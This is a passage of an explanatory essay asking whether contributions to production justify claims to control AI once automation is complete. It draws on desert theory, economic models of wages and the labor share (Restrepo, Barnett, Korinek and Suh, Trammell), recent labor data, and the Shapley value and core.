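# Full Automation and Contribution-Based Claims to Control AI

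## What does it mean to claim a share of AI because of one's contribution?

The contribution principle is the view that each participant in a joint undertaking should receive a share proportional to their contribution. People usually apply it to pay, but some extend it to artificial intelligence, arguing that whoever did the work or put up the money should collect the returns and decide what AI systems do. It would be a problem for the principle if those systems came to do nearly all productive work, because most people would then contribute a tiny part of the total and so receive a tiny share. Economists and philosophers have argued about reward by contribution for more than a century, mostly with factories and salaries in mind, but much of their work also applies to AI.

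### A garden and a machine

The philosopher Thomas Mulligan explained the principle on The Inequality Podcast (2026) with the example of a community garden. Anne contributes twice as much to the harvest as Beth, so Anne deserves twice as much of it. A person's marginal contribution, or marginal product, is the difference between what the group produces with that person and what the others would produce without them after adjusting their work as well as they could. Suppose Anne and Beth together grow 90 kilograms of vegetables. Without Beth, Anne would harvest 60 kilograms, so Beth's marginal contribution is 30. Without Anne, Beth would harvest 30 kilograms, so Anne's is 60.

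Now a neighbor, Carl, brings in a gardening robot, and the harvest rises to 9,000 kilograms. Anne and Beth still add 60 and 30. They have lost no vegetables, but their share of the total has dropped from 100 percent to 1 percent. If each input earns what it adds, the labor share (the part of total income that goes to human work) is now 1 percent too.

Full automation goes further, to a state in which machines can do all economically valuable work, whether or not people still do some of it. Carl's robot could then tend Anne's and Beth's rows too. The two women still add something if robot time is scarce, because their work frees the robot for other jobs, but they add nothing if it has hours to spare. Which case is more realistic is an economic question, and the economist Pascual Restrepo uses a model to give one precise answer.

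In the garden example, the separate contributions sum to the harvest, but often they don't. Evan Behrle, in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*, borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Northcott in which a green fertilizer alone makes a plant grow 2 inches taller, a blue one alone 4 inches, and the two together 14. Removing the green fertilizer would reduce the growth by 10 inches, and removing the blue would reduce it by 12. These marginal contributions sum to 22 inches, but the plant grew only 14, so the fertilizers can't both be credited with their full marginal contributions. Game theorists have rules for dividing a total in such cases, including the Shapley value and the core.

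### Clark's law of wages

The American economist John Bates Clark gave the classic argument that markets already pay people what they contribute. In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), he argued that free competition tends to give labor what labor creates, capital what capital creates, and entrepreneurs what their coordination creates. Employers keep hiring as long as one more worker adds more than the wage, so the wage settles at what the last worker adds. Since workers of the same grade are interchangeable, they all earn that amount. Clark thought bargaining could change pay only a little, because the productivity of labor limits what even shrewd workers can obtain. He meant all this as a tendency. Technology, population and tastes never stop changing, and he was describing where wages would settle if they did.

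Clark's theory contains two claims, which the economist Thomas Nixon Carver distinguished in a 1901 review. One is a prediction that, under perfect competition, each agent of production receives what it creates, and the other is a judgment that each ought to receive it. Clark argued for the prediction at length and mostly took the judgment for granted. He set aside the question of whether the rule is just in the highest sense as "a matter of pure ethics". But he also wrote that if employers regularly kept part of what workers produce, every right-minded man should become a socialist. Luca Fiorito and Massimiliano Vatiero, in *On John Bates Clark's "Naive Productivity Ethics"*, find little doubt that he meant the theory to carry moral weight.

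Carver's main complaint was that Clark had explained what each factor of production earns, not what each person should receive. A follower of the land reformer Henry George could agree that land creates part of the harvest and still deny that the landlord helped produce it. Fiorito and Vatiero report that George Wicker of Dartmouth made the same point about capital in 1910, arguing that proof that a capitalist gets what his capital produces is not proof that he earned it. The objection also applies to AI, since someone could agree that a data center creates part of what AI produces and still deny that the data center's owner helped produce it.

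Clark also called an economy honest if it gives each person what that person creates, and beneficent if that amount grows over time. A fully automated economy could be honest in this sense while paying most people almost nothing for their work. Clark thought that workers who create little and receive all of it might not want to overturn society, but he was guessing about people whose small earnings still covered food and rent.

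### Who defends the principle now

Philosophers have mostly been skeptical of desert, the idea that justice means giving people what they deserve, but the contribution principle has defenders. In *In Defence of Desert*, David Miller holds that one can reasonably argue for paying people according to their economic contribution, but that desert doesn't set a pay scale and so doesn't justify the salaries of today's top executives. Mulligan goes further, treating desert as the whole of economic justice. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State* (2018), he argues that income should follow meritorious contribution, provided everyone starts with equal opportunity. In *Spreading the Wealth Around*, the economist N. Gregory Mankiw (2010) proposes a "Just Deserts Theory", under which a person who contributes more has a right to a higher income, whether or not anyone needs the incentive.

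Mankiw supports this judgment with Clark's prediction that in an idealized competitive market, each factor of production earns the value of its marginal product. One might conclude that each person gets his just deserts, though Mankiw grants that data alone cannot settle whether the theory is right. The economist Robert Solow objected in *Greg Mankiw and the One Percent* that being born clever or good-looking can raise the market value of what a person adds without raising what that person deserves. He said the same of income from parents' wealth. Mulligan would agree about the wealth. On The Inequality Podcast, he described an heir who invests 10 million dollars and draws half a million a year from it, and said that the money's contribution to the economy isn't the heir's own.

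### Income and control

All three of these defenders are talking about income. Claiming control of AI, the power to decide what AI systems do and whom they serve, is different. Carl could give Anne and Beth half the vegetables and still decide what the robot plants, whom it feeds and when it stops. Companies separate income from control when they issue non-voting shares that pay dividends.

The difference matters because a small share of a large total can be a good income, but a small share of control can leave someone with no power to decide anything. Anne eats as well on 60 kilograms out of 9,000 as she did on 60 out of 90. But if she has 60 of 9,000 votes on what the robot does and one other person holds the rest, she decides nothing, however good the robot is.

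An argument for deserved income also does not obviously extend to deserved power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* identifies three main parts of a desert claim: who deserves something, what they deserve, and on what basis. A basis for deserving one thing may not be a basis for deserving another. Writing a good paper is a reason to give a student a high grade, but not a reason to let her run the university. Mulligan himself treats jobs differently from income, because he thinks a job should go to the applicant best able to do it. On The Inequality Podcast, he described the Confucian case for putting able people in government as an argument from good consequences, not from what the rulers deserve. Someone who wanted AI in the hands of its most competent stewards could borrow that argument, but they would then be chosen for their judgment, and their past output would count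 only as evidence of it.

Miller argues in *Principles of Social Justice* that different principles of justice apply to different forms of association. People should be rewarded according to desert when they cooperate for their separate ends, as in a workplace, but treated equally as citizens. If AI systems come to shape the conditions everyone lives under, control of them looks more like political power than like a wage, and contribution would be the wrong basis for distributing it on Miller's view.

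We can set aside legal ownership for now, because being legally entitled to something doesn't show that a person deserves it. The law may entitle a company's owners to direct its AI systems, just as a will may entitle an unkind grandchild to a fortune.

### The argument against contribution

With these terms in place, the case against contribution as a basis for control takes the form of a reductio, an argument that rejects a principle because it leads to an unacceptable conclusion:

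1. Shares of control over AI should match people's contributions to what AI and people jointly produce.
2. Under full automation, most people's contribution is a negligible part of the total.
3. So most people should have almost no share of control.
4. That is unacceptable.
5. So the principle in step 1 is false.

Step 2 is the economic one. Steps 1 and 4 are moral, and steps 3 and 5 are supposed to follow from the others.

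The economic premise could be wrong in two ways. Human work might keep more of its value than the premise implies, for instance if people still want care or company from other people. Or most people might contribute through what they own. If Anne, Beth and Carl each owned a third of the robot, and owning a machine counted as contributing what it makes, each would contribute roughly a third of the harvest. So the premise depends on what the machines can do, who owns them, and whether owners get credit for what their machines make. Mulligan's remark about the heir suggests that at least some owners should not get that credit.

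The argument for step 3 also has a gap. The robot has no claim to the vegetables; Clark thought that only a sentient being has claims. Suppose Carl gets no credit for his machine either. Then only Anne and Beth have claims, and strict proportion divides all 9,000 kilograms between them, two to one. Their shares collapse only if someone else gets credit for the robot's part, whether its owner, its builder, or conceivably the AI system itself. The reductio needs that extra moral premise. Even without it, the principle gives nothing to a neighbor who adds nothing, and that may be a strong enough objection.

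Some critics reject the principle in step 1 even for wages, on grounds unrelated to machines. Toby Napoletano (2024), in *Desert or dignity?*, argues that a wage is one half of an exchange, like the price of a packet of seeds, and that people don't ordinarily deserve what they get in an exchange. Behrle accepts for the sake of argument that people deserve to get out what they put in, but denies that marginal contribution measures what they put in. He imagines a hundred workers who build a magical house of mud and thatch that multiplies any grain put inside by a hundred. The house would still have been built without any one of them, so building it adds nothing to anyone's marginal contribution. Ninety-nine of them then bring one bushel each, and the last brings ten. Measured by marginal contribution, the last worker deserves 1,000 bushels and each of the others 100, although all hundred did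 equal work on the house that multiplied the grain. Behrle thinks modern economies resemble this case. AI may resemble it even more closely, since a language model would hardly change if any one writer's words were removed from its training data, but could not exist without the writers as a group.

Other critics agree that people can deserve rewards for their work, but base this on something other than contribution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* lists effort and the costs people bear at work as alternatives, and Miller (2014), in *Our unfinished debate about market socialism*, recalls that the philosopher G. A. Cohen accepted only effort as a basis. If desert depends on effort, Anne deserves no less for the effort she made when a robot produces a hundred times as much as she does.

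That leaves the verdict in step 4. A determined defender could accept the conclusion and say that people who add almost nothing should have almost no say. A milder reply is that the principle was always meant to work alongside others. The encyclopedia's *Distributive Justice* entry notes that desert principles usually cover only working adults and leave basic needs to other principles. This reply is fairly strong for income, because a defender can guarantee everyone a minimum and distribute the rest by contribution. It is weaker for control, because a minimum say large enough to matter reduces other people's say, and the defender then has to explain how much of the original rule survives.

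### Being owed a share and being able to get one

A separate worry, often raised alongside the reductio, is that people whose work nobody needs have little bargaining power. Workers have won better terms partly by threatening to stop working, and the threat is effective only if the other side would lose something. If Beth stops working in the garden after the robot arrives, Carl loses at most 30 of 9,000 kilograms, which he might not notice.

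This is a worry about leverage, the ability to get better terms by threatening to harm the other side or withhold something it needs. It is easy to confuse with the worry about justice because both involve a person's marginal contribution, which determines what she deserves, if the principle is right, and also limits what her employer would lose if she left. Mankiw closely links the two in a second argument for his theory. He says that any group that feels poorly rewarded should be free to leave society and form a smaller one, and that in a large economy only competitive market outcomes are compatible with this freedom. But the right to leave gives a group only what it could produce after leaving.

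Economists also disagree about how closely pay reflects contribution. *Just Deserts?*, an essay from the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts, disputes Mankiw's reliance on marginal productivity and points to differences in bargaining power. If that is right, pay is already poor evidence of what people contribute, and people who lose bargaining power could lose income even if they contribute as much as before.

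Being owed something is different from having the leverage to get it. An infant has no leverage but is still owed care, while a gang that can cut the power to a data center has plenty of leverage but is owed nothing for it. Refuting the contribution principle would therefore not give Beth any leverage over Carl, and Carl's ability to ignore her would not show that she deserves to be ignored. The moral argument and the worry about bargaining both rest on the economic premise that machines would leave most people's work adding almost nothing.

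## Would people's contribution to production fall to zero?

The argument against contribution-based claims holds only if people's work becomes a negligible part of total production. "Negligible" could mean that a person adds nothing, so production would be the same without her. It could mean that she adds something, but less than the cost of her food. Or it could mean that she adds as much as she does today, but total production is so large that her share rounds to zero. Most economists who have modeled full automation expect people's share to collapse, but they disagree about what would happen to wages.

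### From a product to a sum

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work, such as growing food or caring for the sick. People can do each kind, and so can machines if they have enough compute, the computing capacity available to run AI systems. The quantity of any one kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labor assigned to it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one unit of human labor. If nobody knows how to make a machine do the work, α is infinite.

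Restrepo then assumes that researchers develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of economically valuable work with some finite amount of compute. He also assumes that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit, although it is finite at any given moment. For physical jobs, he counts the energy that machines use as part of compute. He gives even a therapist's human touch a finite α, because he doubts that people would insist on a human therapist if they could have a tireless team of world experts who knew them perfectly. Such a team might still use too much compute to be worth running.

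He also sorts work by how much growth depends on it. Work is a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, and his examples include producing energy and delivering goods. If the supply of such work stayed fixed while everything else expanded, its value would rise without limit. Other work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely without more of it and without its price rising without limit. His suggested examples are crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

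Suppose, for example, that 100 people live by growing food and delivering it, and that their output is the square root of the product of the amount grown and the amount delivered. Both jobs are bottlenecks because each is of little use without the other. With no machines, 50 people grow food, 50 deliver it, and output is 50.

Suppose we now add 10,000 units of compute, running machines that can grow food but can't deliver it. Each unit can grow as much food as one person. All 100 people switch to deliveries, and output rises to 1,000, the square root of the product of 10,000 units of compute and 100 workers. Because output depends on this product, every new machine makes the delivery workers more valuable. One more worker would add about 5 to output, ten times as much as before, and half of all income goes to wages.

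Finally, suppose engineers automate deliveries too, and it takes 4 units of compute to do one person's work. A delivery worker is now worth the 4 units of compute that she frees for other uses, so the 100 people add the equivalent of 400 units to the existing 10,000. The best plan puts half of the 10,400 into each job, which gives 5,200 units of food and 1,300 of deliveries. Output is 2,600, a quarter of the 10,400, because the contributions of people and compute are now added together rather than multiplied.

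| | No machines | Machines grow food | Machines do both jobs | Both jobs, with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Output | 50 | 1,000 | 2,600 | 250,100 |
| Wage per person | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Labor share | 100% | 50% | 3.8% | 0.04% |

Restrepo proves this for any economy with constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling every input doubles output. Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, output settles at

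Y = A(Q + H) + N

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, A is the output that one more unit of compute yields, and H is human labor measured in compute. The last term, N, is the output of people whose skills go into supplementary work that firms have not found worth automating.

People can keep a job to themselves only if the economy can grow without more of it. If only people delivered food, for example, the amount delivered would stay fixed while the amount produced grew. Another delivery would then become so valuable that someone would use compute to provide it. Comparative advantage, the principle that two countries gain by each specializing in what it does relatively best, therefore doesn't guarantee that machines will leave some jobs to people permanently.

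### Wages level off and the share keeps falling

Restrepo assumes competitive markets, in which a worker's wage equals what she adds to production. After full automation, that amount is A times the compute needed to replace her in whichever job she can do that requires the most compute. It is above zero because compute used to replace her can't be used for anything else at the same time. Anne and Beth added nothing to the garden if Carl's robot had spare hours, but in Restrepo's economy there is always another use for compute.

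People doing supplementary work that only humans do earn less than the cost of the compute that could replace them, since firms would automate the work if wages rose to that level. So human-only jobs can survive in the model, but their wages can't rise indefinitely.

Because total wages have a ceiling and output doesn't, the labor share falls toward zero. It can't exceed H/(Q + H), people's share of the economy's compute when their labor is counted as compute. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second. At the top of that range, 8 billion people amount to 8 × 10^27. People then make up about 44 percent of the total if machines supply 10^28, and less than 1 percent if machines supply 10^30. Restrepo puts the economy's present capacity at about 10^21 and its possible long-run capacity at 10^54. At that long-run capacity, people's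 share would be below one part in 10^26.

The formula depends on the compute needed to do a person's job. The brain figures are only a stand-in for that amount, and the two may be far apart. If machines could do each person's most demanding work with 10^15 operations per second, people's share would already be below 0.1 percent when machines supplied 10^28 operations per second.

Compute might also stop growing well before 10^30. Reaching it from 10^21 takes about 30 doublings, or 60 years at one doubling every two years. In *Discussion*, a published comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) warn that chips are approaching physical limits. They show that annual gains in microprocessor performance fell from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold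 increase in training compute would have, while better hardware contributed a factor of 45.

Better algorithms reduce people's share of production just as more compute does. Suppose new algorithms halve the compute needed for every kind of work. Each person's labor is then worth half as many units of compute, but each unit produces twice as much, so the wage stays the same. People's share falls because their labor is now equivalent to a smaller fraction of the total compute.

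The title of Restrepo's chapter refers to what would happen if people stopped working. He writes that today the economy would collapse if half of us stopped. In the small economy above, losing half the workers cuts output from 1,000 to about 707 when machines can only grow food. When machines can do both jobs, it cuts output from 2,600 to 2,550, so a strike would cost employers far less.

Even so, wages might keep rising while people's share of output fell. Restrepo extends the model to scientific research, which AI systems can also do with enough compute, so technology improves as compute grows. Better technology multiplies everything the economy makes, including what each worker adds. In one case his equations allow, compute grows by 10 percent a year, technology and wages by 5 percent, and output by 15 percent, so people's share falls toward zero even though they get richer every year.

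### Whether wages could fall as well

Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it. Suppose a representative 1 percent of workers moved to a "no-AGI zone", where they produced things the old way. With constant returns to scale, they would produce 1 percent of what the whole workforce used to. The rest of the economy would lose what those workers had been adding, which is 1 percent of total wages after AGI. Competitive markets already arrange production as well as possible, so the move can't raise total output. The loss must therefore be at least as large as the gain, so total wages after AGI must be at least as high as before.

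The argument resembles Mankiw's point about a group that may leave and form a smaller society. It covers workers as a whole, so some could lose while others gained. It also compares full automation with an economy that has no compute. In the small economy above, automating everything raises the wage from 0.5 to 1 compared with having no machines, but cuts it from 5 to 1 compared with having machines that only grow food. The second comparison is closer to the situation of today's workers, who already have machines that make their labor more valuable.

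Thompson and colleagues object that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They cite research by David Autor and Thompson that found wages have historically fallen when automation disproportionately took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's own account of the transition allows for such losses. If progress in algorithms sets the pace of automation, workers who alone could do a bottleneck task lose their scarcity premium as soon as machines can do it. If compute is the constraint, firms automate gradually and total wages rise during the transition.

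Wages could collapse even before machines can do everything. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by how much compute they require and assume that those requiring the least are automated first. At first this raises wages, because people can concentrate on the remaining tasks, which the economy needs in proportion to the automated ones. As automation continues, people crowd into fewer tasks while capital is spread across more. Labor stops being scarce once the automated fraction of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labor. With ten units of capital for each unit of labor, that fraction is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Beyond that point, a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital.

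In their example with that ratio, wages peak when machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent to their level before any automation. This "collapse" is therefore compatible with Restrepo's guarantee. Labor's share of income falls even more abruptly. By their formula, it is about 91 percent when machines can do 80 percent of tasks and 9 percent when they can do 91 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because the example holds capital fixed and assumes that tasks are very poor substitutes for one another. If capital accumulates quickly enough and some tasks remain out of machines' reach, labor can become scarce again and wages can recover. Korinek and Suh also find that society could keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge.

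Restrepo acknowledges another weakness of the no-AGI zone. Its residents need land and energy, and if these are scarce, they have to outbid the AGI economy for them. The old way of producing things may no longer earn enough to cover the rent. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he says, the combined income from labor, land and other scarce resources would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people who can work own no land, so they would not gain from higher rents.

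Scarce land is also the basis of a gloomier forecast published by the research group Epoch AI. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, starts from a standard production function in which output depends on labor and capital:

Y = A L^a K^b

The wage is what one more unit of labor adds to output, or aA L^(a−1) K^b, where A is the level of technology, L is labor and K is capital. AI systems that can do any job count as extra labor, so running many of them raises L. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, wages fall by about 84 percent if L grows a hundredfold while factories, roads and other capital stay the same. If capital grows a hundredfold too, wages don't change.

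Barnett then adds land, which investment can't increase. If the exponents are 0.6 for labor, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a hundredfold increase in both labor and capital lowers wages by about 37 percent, and a millionfold increase lowers them by about 75 percent. Better technology can offset this, and Barnett thinks it probably will for many years, but he doesn't think it can forever. Even at 1 percent growth a year, productivity would multiply by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

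Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth pushed wages down until people could barely live on them, but starvation then reduced the number of workers and stopped the fall. If AI systems can replace human workers, wages could fall below that level. Owners will keep adding machines as long as the machines earn more than they cost to run, and a machine may cost less to run than a person costs to feed. Barnett adds that comparative advantage doesn't prevent this, because it ensures that people can gain from trade but not that they gain enough to buy food.

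Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. Those odds are his own judgment rather than a result of the model. His argument does show that Restrepo's guarantee depends on treating compute and human skill as the only scarce resources. Thompson and colleagues make a similar point about materials such as rare earth minerals. Barnett also says that he is forecasting wages, and that people could live well on dividends, government support or charity, though whether they would be entitled to that income is a separate question.

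### Work that people want from people

So far the models have assumed that buyers care about what they get and not about who makes it. But some people want a human singer, and a perfect robot singer wouldn't satisfy them. The economist Philip Trammell calls such goods "human-intrinsic" and examines whether they could keep the labor share high in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay published by a research group. He begins with a case in which they do:

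u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here u is a person's well-being, K is the quantity of goods that machines make, and L is the quantity that people make. She cares much more about machine-made goods, which can give her up to 10 units of well-being, while human-made goods can give her at most 1.

In a competitive market, prices are proportional to how much buyers value one more unit. Suppose L stays at 1. Human-made goods account for about 9 percent of the consumer's spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5, and nearly 99 percent when K is 10. As K grows, she has so much of everything machines make that one more unit is worth almost nothing to her, and the price of these goods falls faster than their quantity rises. Because there is never more than one worker per person, the share of income going to human work approaches 100 percent, even though machines supply almost all of her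 well-being.

This mathematical result is sound, and Trammell thinks standard growth models underrate the possibility because they lump all goods into a single "output". He still expects the labor share to fall toward zero in the long run. One of his reasons is that other things in limited supply besides human performances, such as natural beaches, historical artifacts, minerals and patented products, could also take a growing part of people's budgets. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation come to less than 0.6 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), while mining makes up 1.2 percent. People may also never get enough of some machine-made goods. An army needs more weapons than its rival, however many both have, and a philanthropist can always find someone else to help.

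Attention is limited too. Most people wouldn't spend an evening at a mediocre play, even for free, if they could watch a much better film. As machine-made entertainment improves, spending an hour with a human performer means giving up something better, so demand for human work could drop even among people who like it. Trammell's formula leaves this out because it treats the value of human-made goods as fixed, however good the alternatives become.

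Trammell expects advanced AI to keep inventing things worth buying, so that its products never become as worthless at the margin as they do in his example. Songs still account for almost none of the economy, although an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend nearly all their income on songs. People instead spent their money on new inventions such as cars and smartphones, which no number of horses could replace. Similarly, Coca-Cola Original fell from over half of US soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today, even though nobody else can make it, because other companies kept inventing drinks people liked.

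The analogy has a weakness, since people may not see a human being as just another brand. Trammell grants that people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers play, even though computers have been the better players for decades. This is good evidence that some demand for human work would survive, but much weaker evidence that the demand would support most of the population. Trammell points out that a few top entertainers could keep the labor share above zero while everyone else's wages dwindled as a share of GDP. That outcome would support the premise that most people would contribute a negligible share almost as well as a labor share of zero would.

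Thompson and colleagues use athletes to make a related objection to Restrepo. They find it hard to imagine compute replacing athletes, because people pay partly to see human struggle and achievement. If so, full automation in Restrepo's strict sense may never arrive. But they add that it may not be necessary for output to grow without limit, as long as machines can do enough of the other work. Athletes would still compete, as a small part of a much larger economy.

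### What has happened so far

The US labor share is falling but is still far from zero. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 53.0 percent of output in the nonfarm business sector, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026), down from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). On a broader measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

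Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay and benefits rose by 1.0 percent after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.1 percent. Workers received more per hour but a smaller share of output, as in the models, though the change was small and covered only one year. If the labor share kept falling at its average pace since 2000, it would take about 130 years to reach zero. That isn't a forecast, and Korinek and Suh's example shows why a high labor share is little reassurance about the future.

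AI also can't explain most of the decline. The share had been falling for decades, which GDN Online attributes to weaker unions and companies moving factory jobs abroad. It describes AI as only a possible recent cause. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in November 2026 that AI had displaced relatively few workers so far and had added some jobs. But Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026) also reports that he saw signs that AI may be replacing labor in some sectors, "especially for younger, less-experienced workers".

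Layoff announcements are harder to interpret. US employers blamed AI for 121,401 of the 617,189 job cuts they announced from January through October 2026, about a fifth, according to the Taiwanese news report *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). They had blamed AI for less than half as many cuts in all of 2025. Yet they blamed it for only 1,265 in October 2026, the lowest monthly figure of the year. These numbers are based on the reasons employers gave, and a company may prefer to blame new technology for cuts it would have made anyway. They also leave out people companies never hired.

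The ability of AI systems to do paid work is changing much faster than employment. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to test AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent's score is the percentage of projects on which evaluators judge its work at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

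In Restrepo's terms, the index measures how much of this work has a finite α. It covers only projects that people can do remotely on a computer, so it is little guide to nursing or plumbing. It also doesn't measure how much of the work firms will automate, because a machine that can do a job may still cost more than a person. Thompson and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis of tasks that computer vision could already do. It estimated that hiring people would remain cheaper in some cases for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Still, an increase from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in 13 months makes it hard to dismiss full automation as a distant hypothetical, at least for work on a computer.

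The claim that people's contribution would fall to zero is therefore best supported if it refers to their share of total production. Even that depends on AI becoming able to do nearly all the work that growth requires while compute keeps expanding. The amount a person adds to production would stay above zero as long as compute is scarce. Whether she could live on it would depend largely on how scarce land and energy became and who owned them.

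## What share do the standard contribution rules give people after automation?

Paying people in proportion to their contributions requires a way to measure those contributions. Marginal contributions aren't enough, because they can sum to more than the group produced, as they did for the two fertilizers. Game theorists have two standard rules for such cases. The Shapley value gives each participant an exact amount, while the core rules out only divisions that some participants could improve on by leaving. Under either rule, people's share becomes tiny once machines can produce nearly everything without them.

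### From marginal contributions to exact shares

Both rules start from a list of what each possible group could produce by itself. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, writes v(S) for the amount that a group S can be sure of, whatever everyone else does. Now imagine the participants arriving one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each newcomer adds something to what the people already there could produce, and a participant's Shapley value is the average of these additions:

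φᵢ = E[v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]

Here Pᵢ is the group that arrived before participant i, and E means the average over all orders. The green fertilizer adds 2 inches if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 6 inches. The blue one adds 4 or 12, so its value is 8 inches. The two values add up to 14 inches, the plant's total growth.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* gives the three axioms from which Shapley derived the rule in 1953. Efficiency means that the people who add something to at least one group share the whole total. Symmetry means that people who play the same part get the same amount. Linearity means that each person gets the same amount whether people divide the proceeds of two undertakings separately or add them together first. No other rule satisfies all three.

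Suppose Dan adds nothing to any group he could join. The others then produce the whole total without him, and under the efficiency axiom they share all of it, so Dan gets nothing.

The core is the set of divisions that no group could improve on for its own members by leaving and acting alone. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, treats the core mainly as a prediction of what people will agree to, and the Shapley value mainly as a view of what they should get. The economist Francis Edgeworth described the idea behind the core in 1881. Serrano credits Donald Gillies with defining it in game theory. Zhao (2018), in *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley*, says that Shapley defined it first, in 1955.

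### Labor and the machine owner

In a simple example, an economy has two parties, labor (all workers acting together) and the owner of the machines. Before automation, labor can make 20 by itself, the owner can make nothing without workers, and together they make 100. Labor adds 20 if it arrives first and 100 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is the average, 60, and the owner gets the other 40. The core allows labor anything from 20 to 100, because labor would reject less than 20 and the owner can make nothing alone.

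Now suppose the machines no longer need workers. The owner makes 1,000 alone and 1,030 with labor's help. Labor still adds 20 if it arrives first, but only 30 if it arrives second, so its Shapley value is 25. The core allows labor only 20 to 30, since the owner would refuse any share below 1,000. If the owner then acquires a hundred times as many machines, labor's Shapley value is still 25.

| | Before automation | After automation | After, with 100 times the machines |
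|---|---|---|---|
| Labor alone | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Owner alone | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Both together | 100 | 1,030 | 100,030 |
| Labor's Shapley value | 60 | 25 | 25 |
| Labor's share of the total | 60% | 2.4% | 0.025% |
| What the core allows labor | 20 to 100 | 20 to 30 | 20 to 30 |

With two parties, labor's Shapley value is always the midpoint of the range the core allows it. Shapley (1965) proved a general version of this in *Notes on N-Person Games VII* for convex games, in which a participant adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller one. In these games, the value is the center of gravity of the core's extreme points. Automation leaves the bottom of labor's range at 20 but lowers the top from 100 to 30.

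Dividing the total in proportion to marginal contributions gives similar results. Before automation, labor's marginal contribution is 100 and the owner's is 80, so labor gets 100/180 of the total, or about 56. After automation, the marginal contributions are 30 and 1,010, so labor gets about 30.

In the garden, Anne and Beth kept all their vegetables when the robot arrived, and only their share of the total fell. In this example, labor's income falls by more than half while output grows tenfold. Labor used to earn most of its income by making the owner's machines useful, but the machines now work without it. If the owner also bought all the land, so that labor alone made nothing, and the other numbers stayed the same, labor's value after automation would fall further, to 15.

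### Why labor's amount stops growing

The axioms explain why labor gets 25 however many machines the owner has. We can split the economy after automation into two undertakings. In the first, the owner makes 1,000 whether or not labor takes part. In the second, labor alone makes 20, the owner alone makes 0, and both together make 30. Labor gets nothing from the first undertaking because it adds nothing to it. In the second, labor adds 20 if it joins first and 30 if it joins after the owner, so it gets the average, 25. By linearity, labor's total is the sum of its shares in the two undertakings, which is 25. Replacing 1,000 with 100,000 changes only the first undertaking, so labor still gets 25.

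Someone who thinks 25 is too little therefore has to reject one of the axioms or dispute the description of the economy. When we write in that description that the owner "alone" makes 1,000, we already assume that output from the owner's machines counts as the owner's contribution, which the axioms don't establish.

The result also follows from Restrepo's formula for output after full automation, although he uses the formula to derive competitive wages and the extension to these two rules is not his. Leave aside for a moment the supplementary work that machines don't do. Output is then A(Q + H), where Q is compute, H is human labor measured in compute, and A is what a unit of compute yields. An owner who holds all the compute makes AQ alone and A(Q + H) with labor. Labor therefore adds AH, an amount that doesn't depend on Q. Let w be what labor could make without any compute. Then:

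labor's Shapley value = (w + AH)/2

and the core allows labor anything from w to AH. Restrepo's argument about the no-AGI zone implies that AH is at least w, so this range always contains something. As Q grows, both ends stay where they are and labor's share of the total approaches zero.

Putting the supplementary work back changes little. Labor can still add only a fixed maximum, set by the compute that could replace it. Better technology that raised A would increase both labor's amount and the owner's output in the same proportion.

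In the small economy of growing and delivering food, more compute raises labor's Shapley value only while machines need people. Labor can make 50 alone. When machines can only grow food, they make nothing alone and 1,000 with the workers, so labor's value is 525. With 100 times the compute, output rises to 10,000 and labor's value to 5,025. Once machines can do both jobs, they make 2,500 alone and 2,600 with the workers, so labor's value is 75, and a hundredfold increase in compute doesn't change it.

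### A hundred workers or one union

So far all the workers have acted as one party. Most real workers deal individually with employers, and before automation this makes a large difference.

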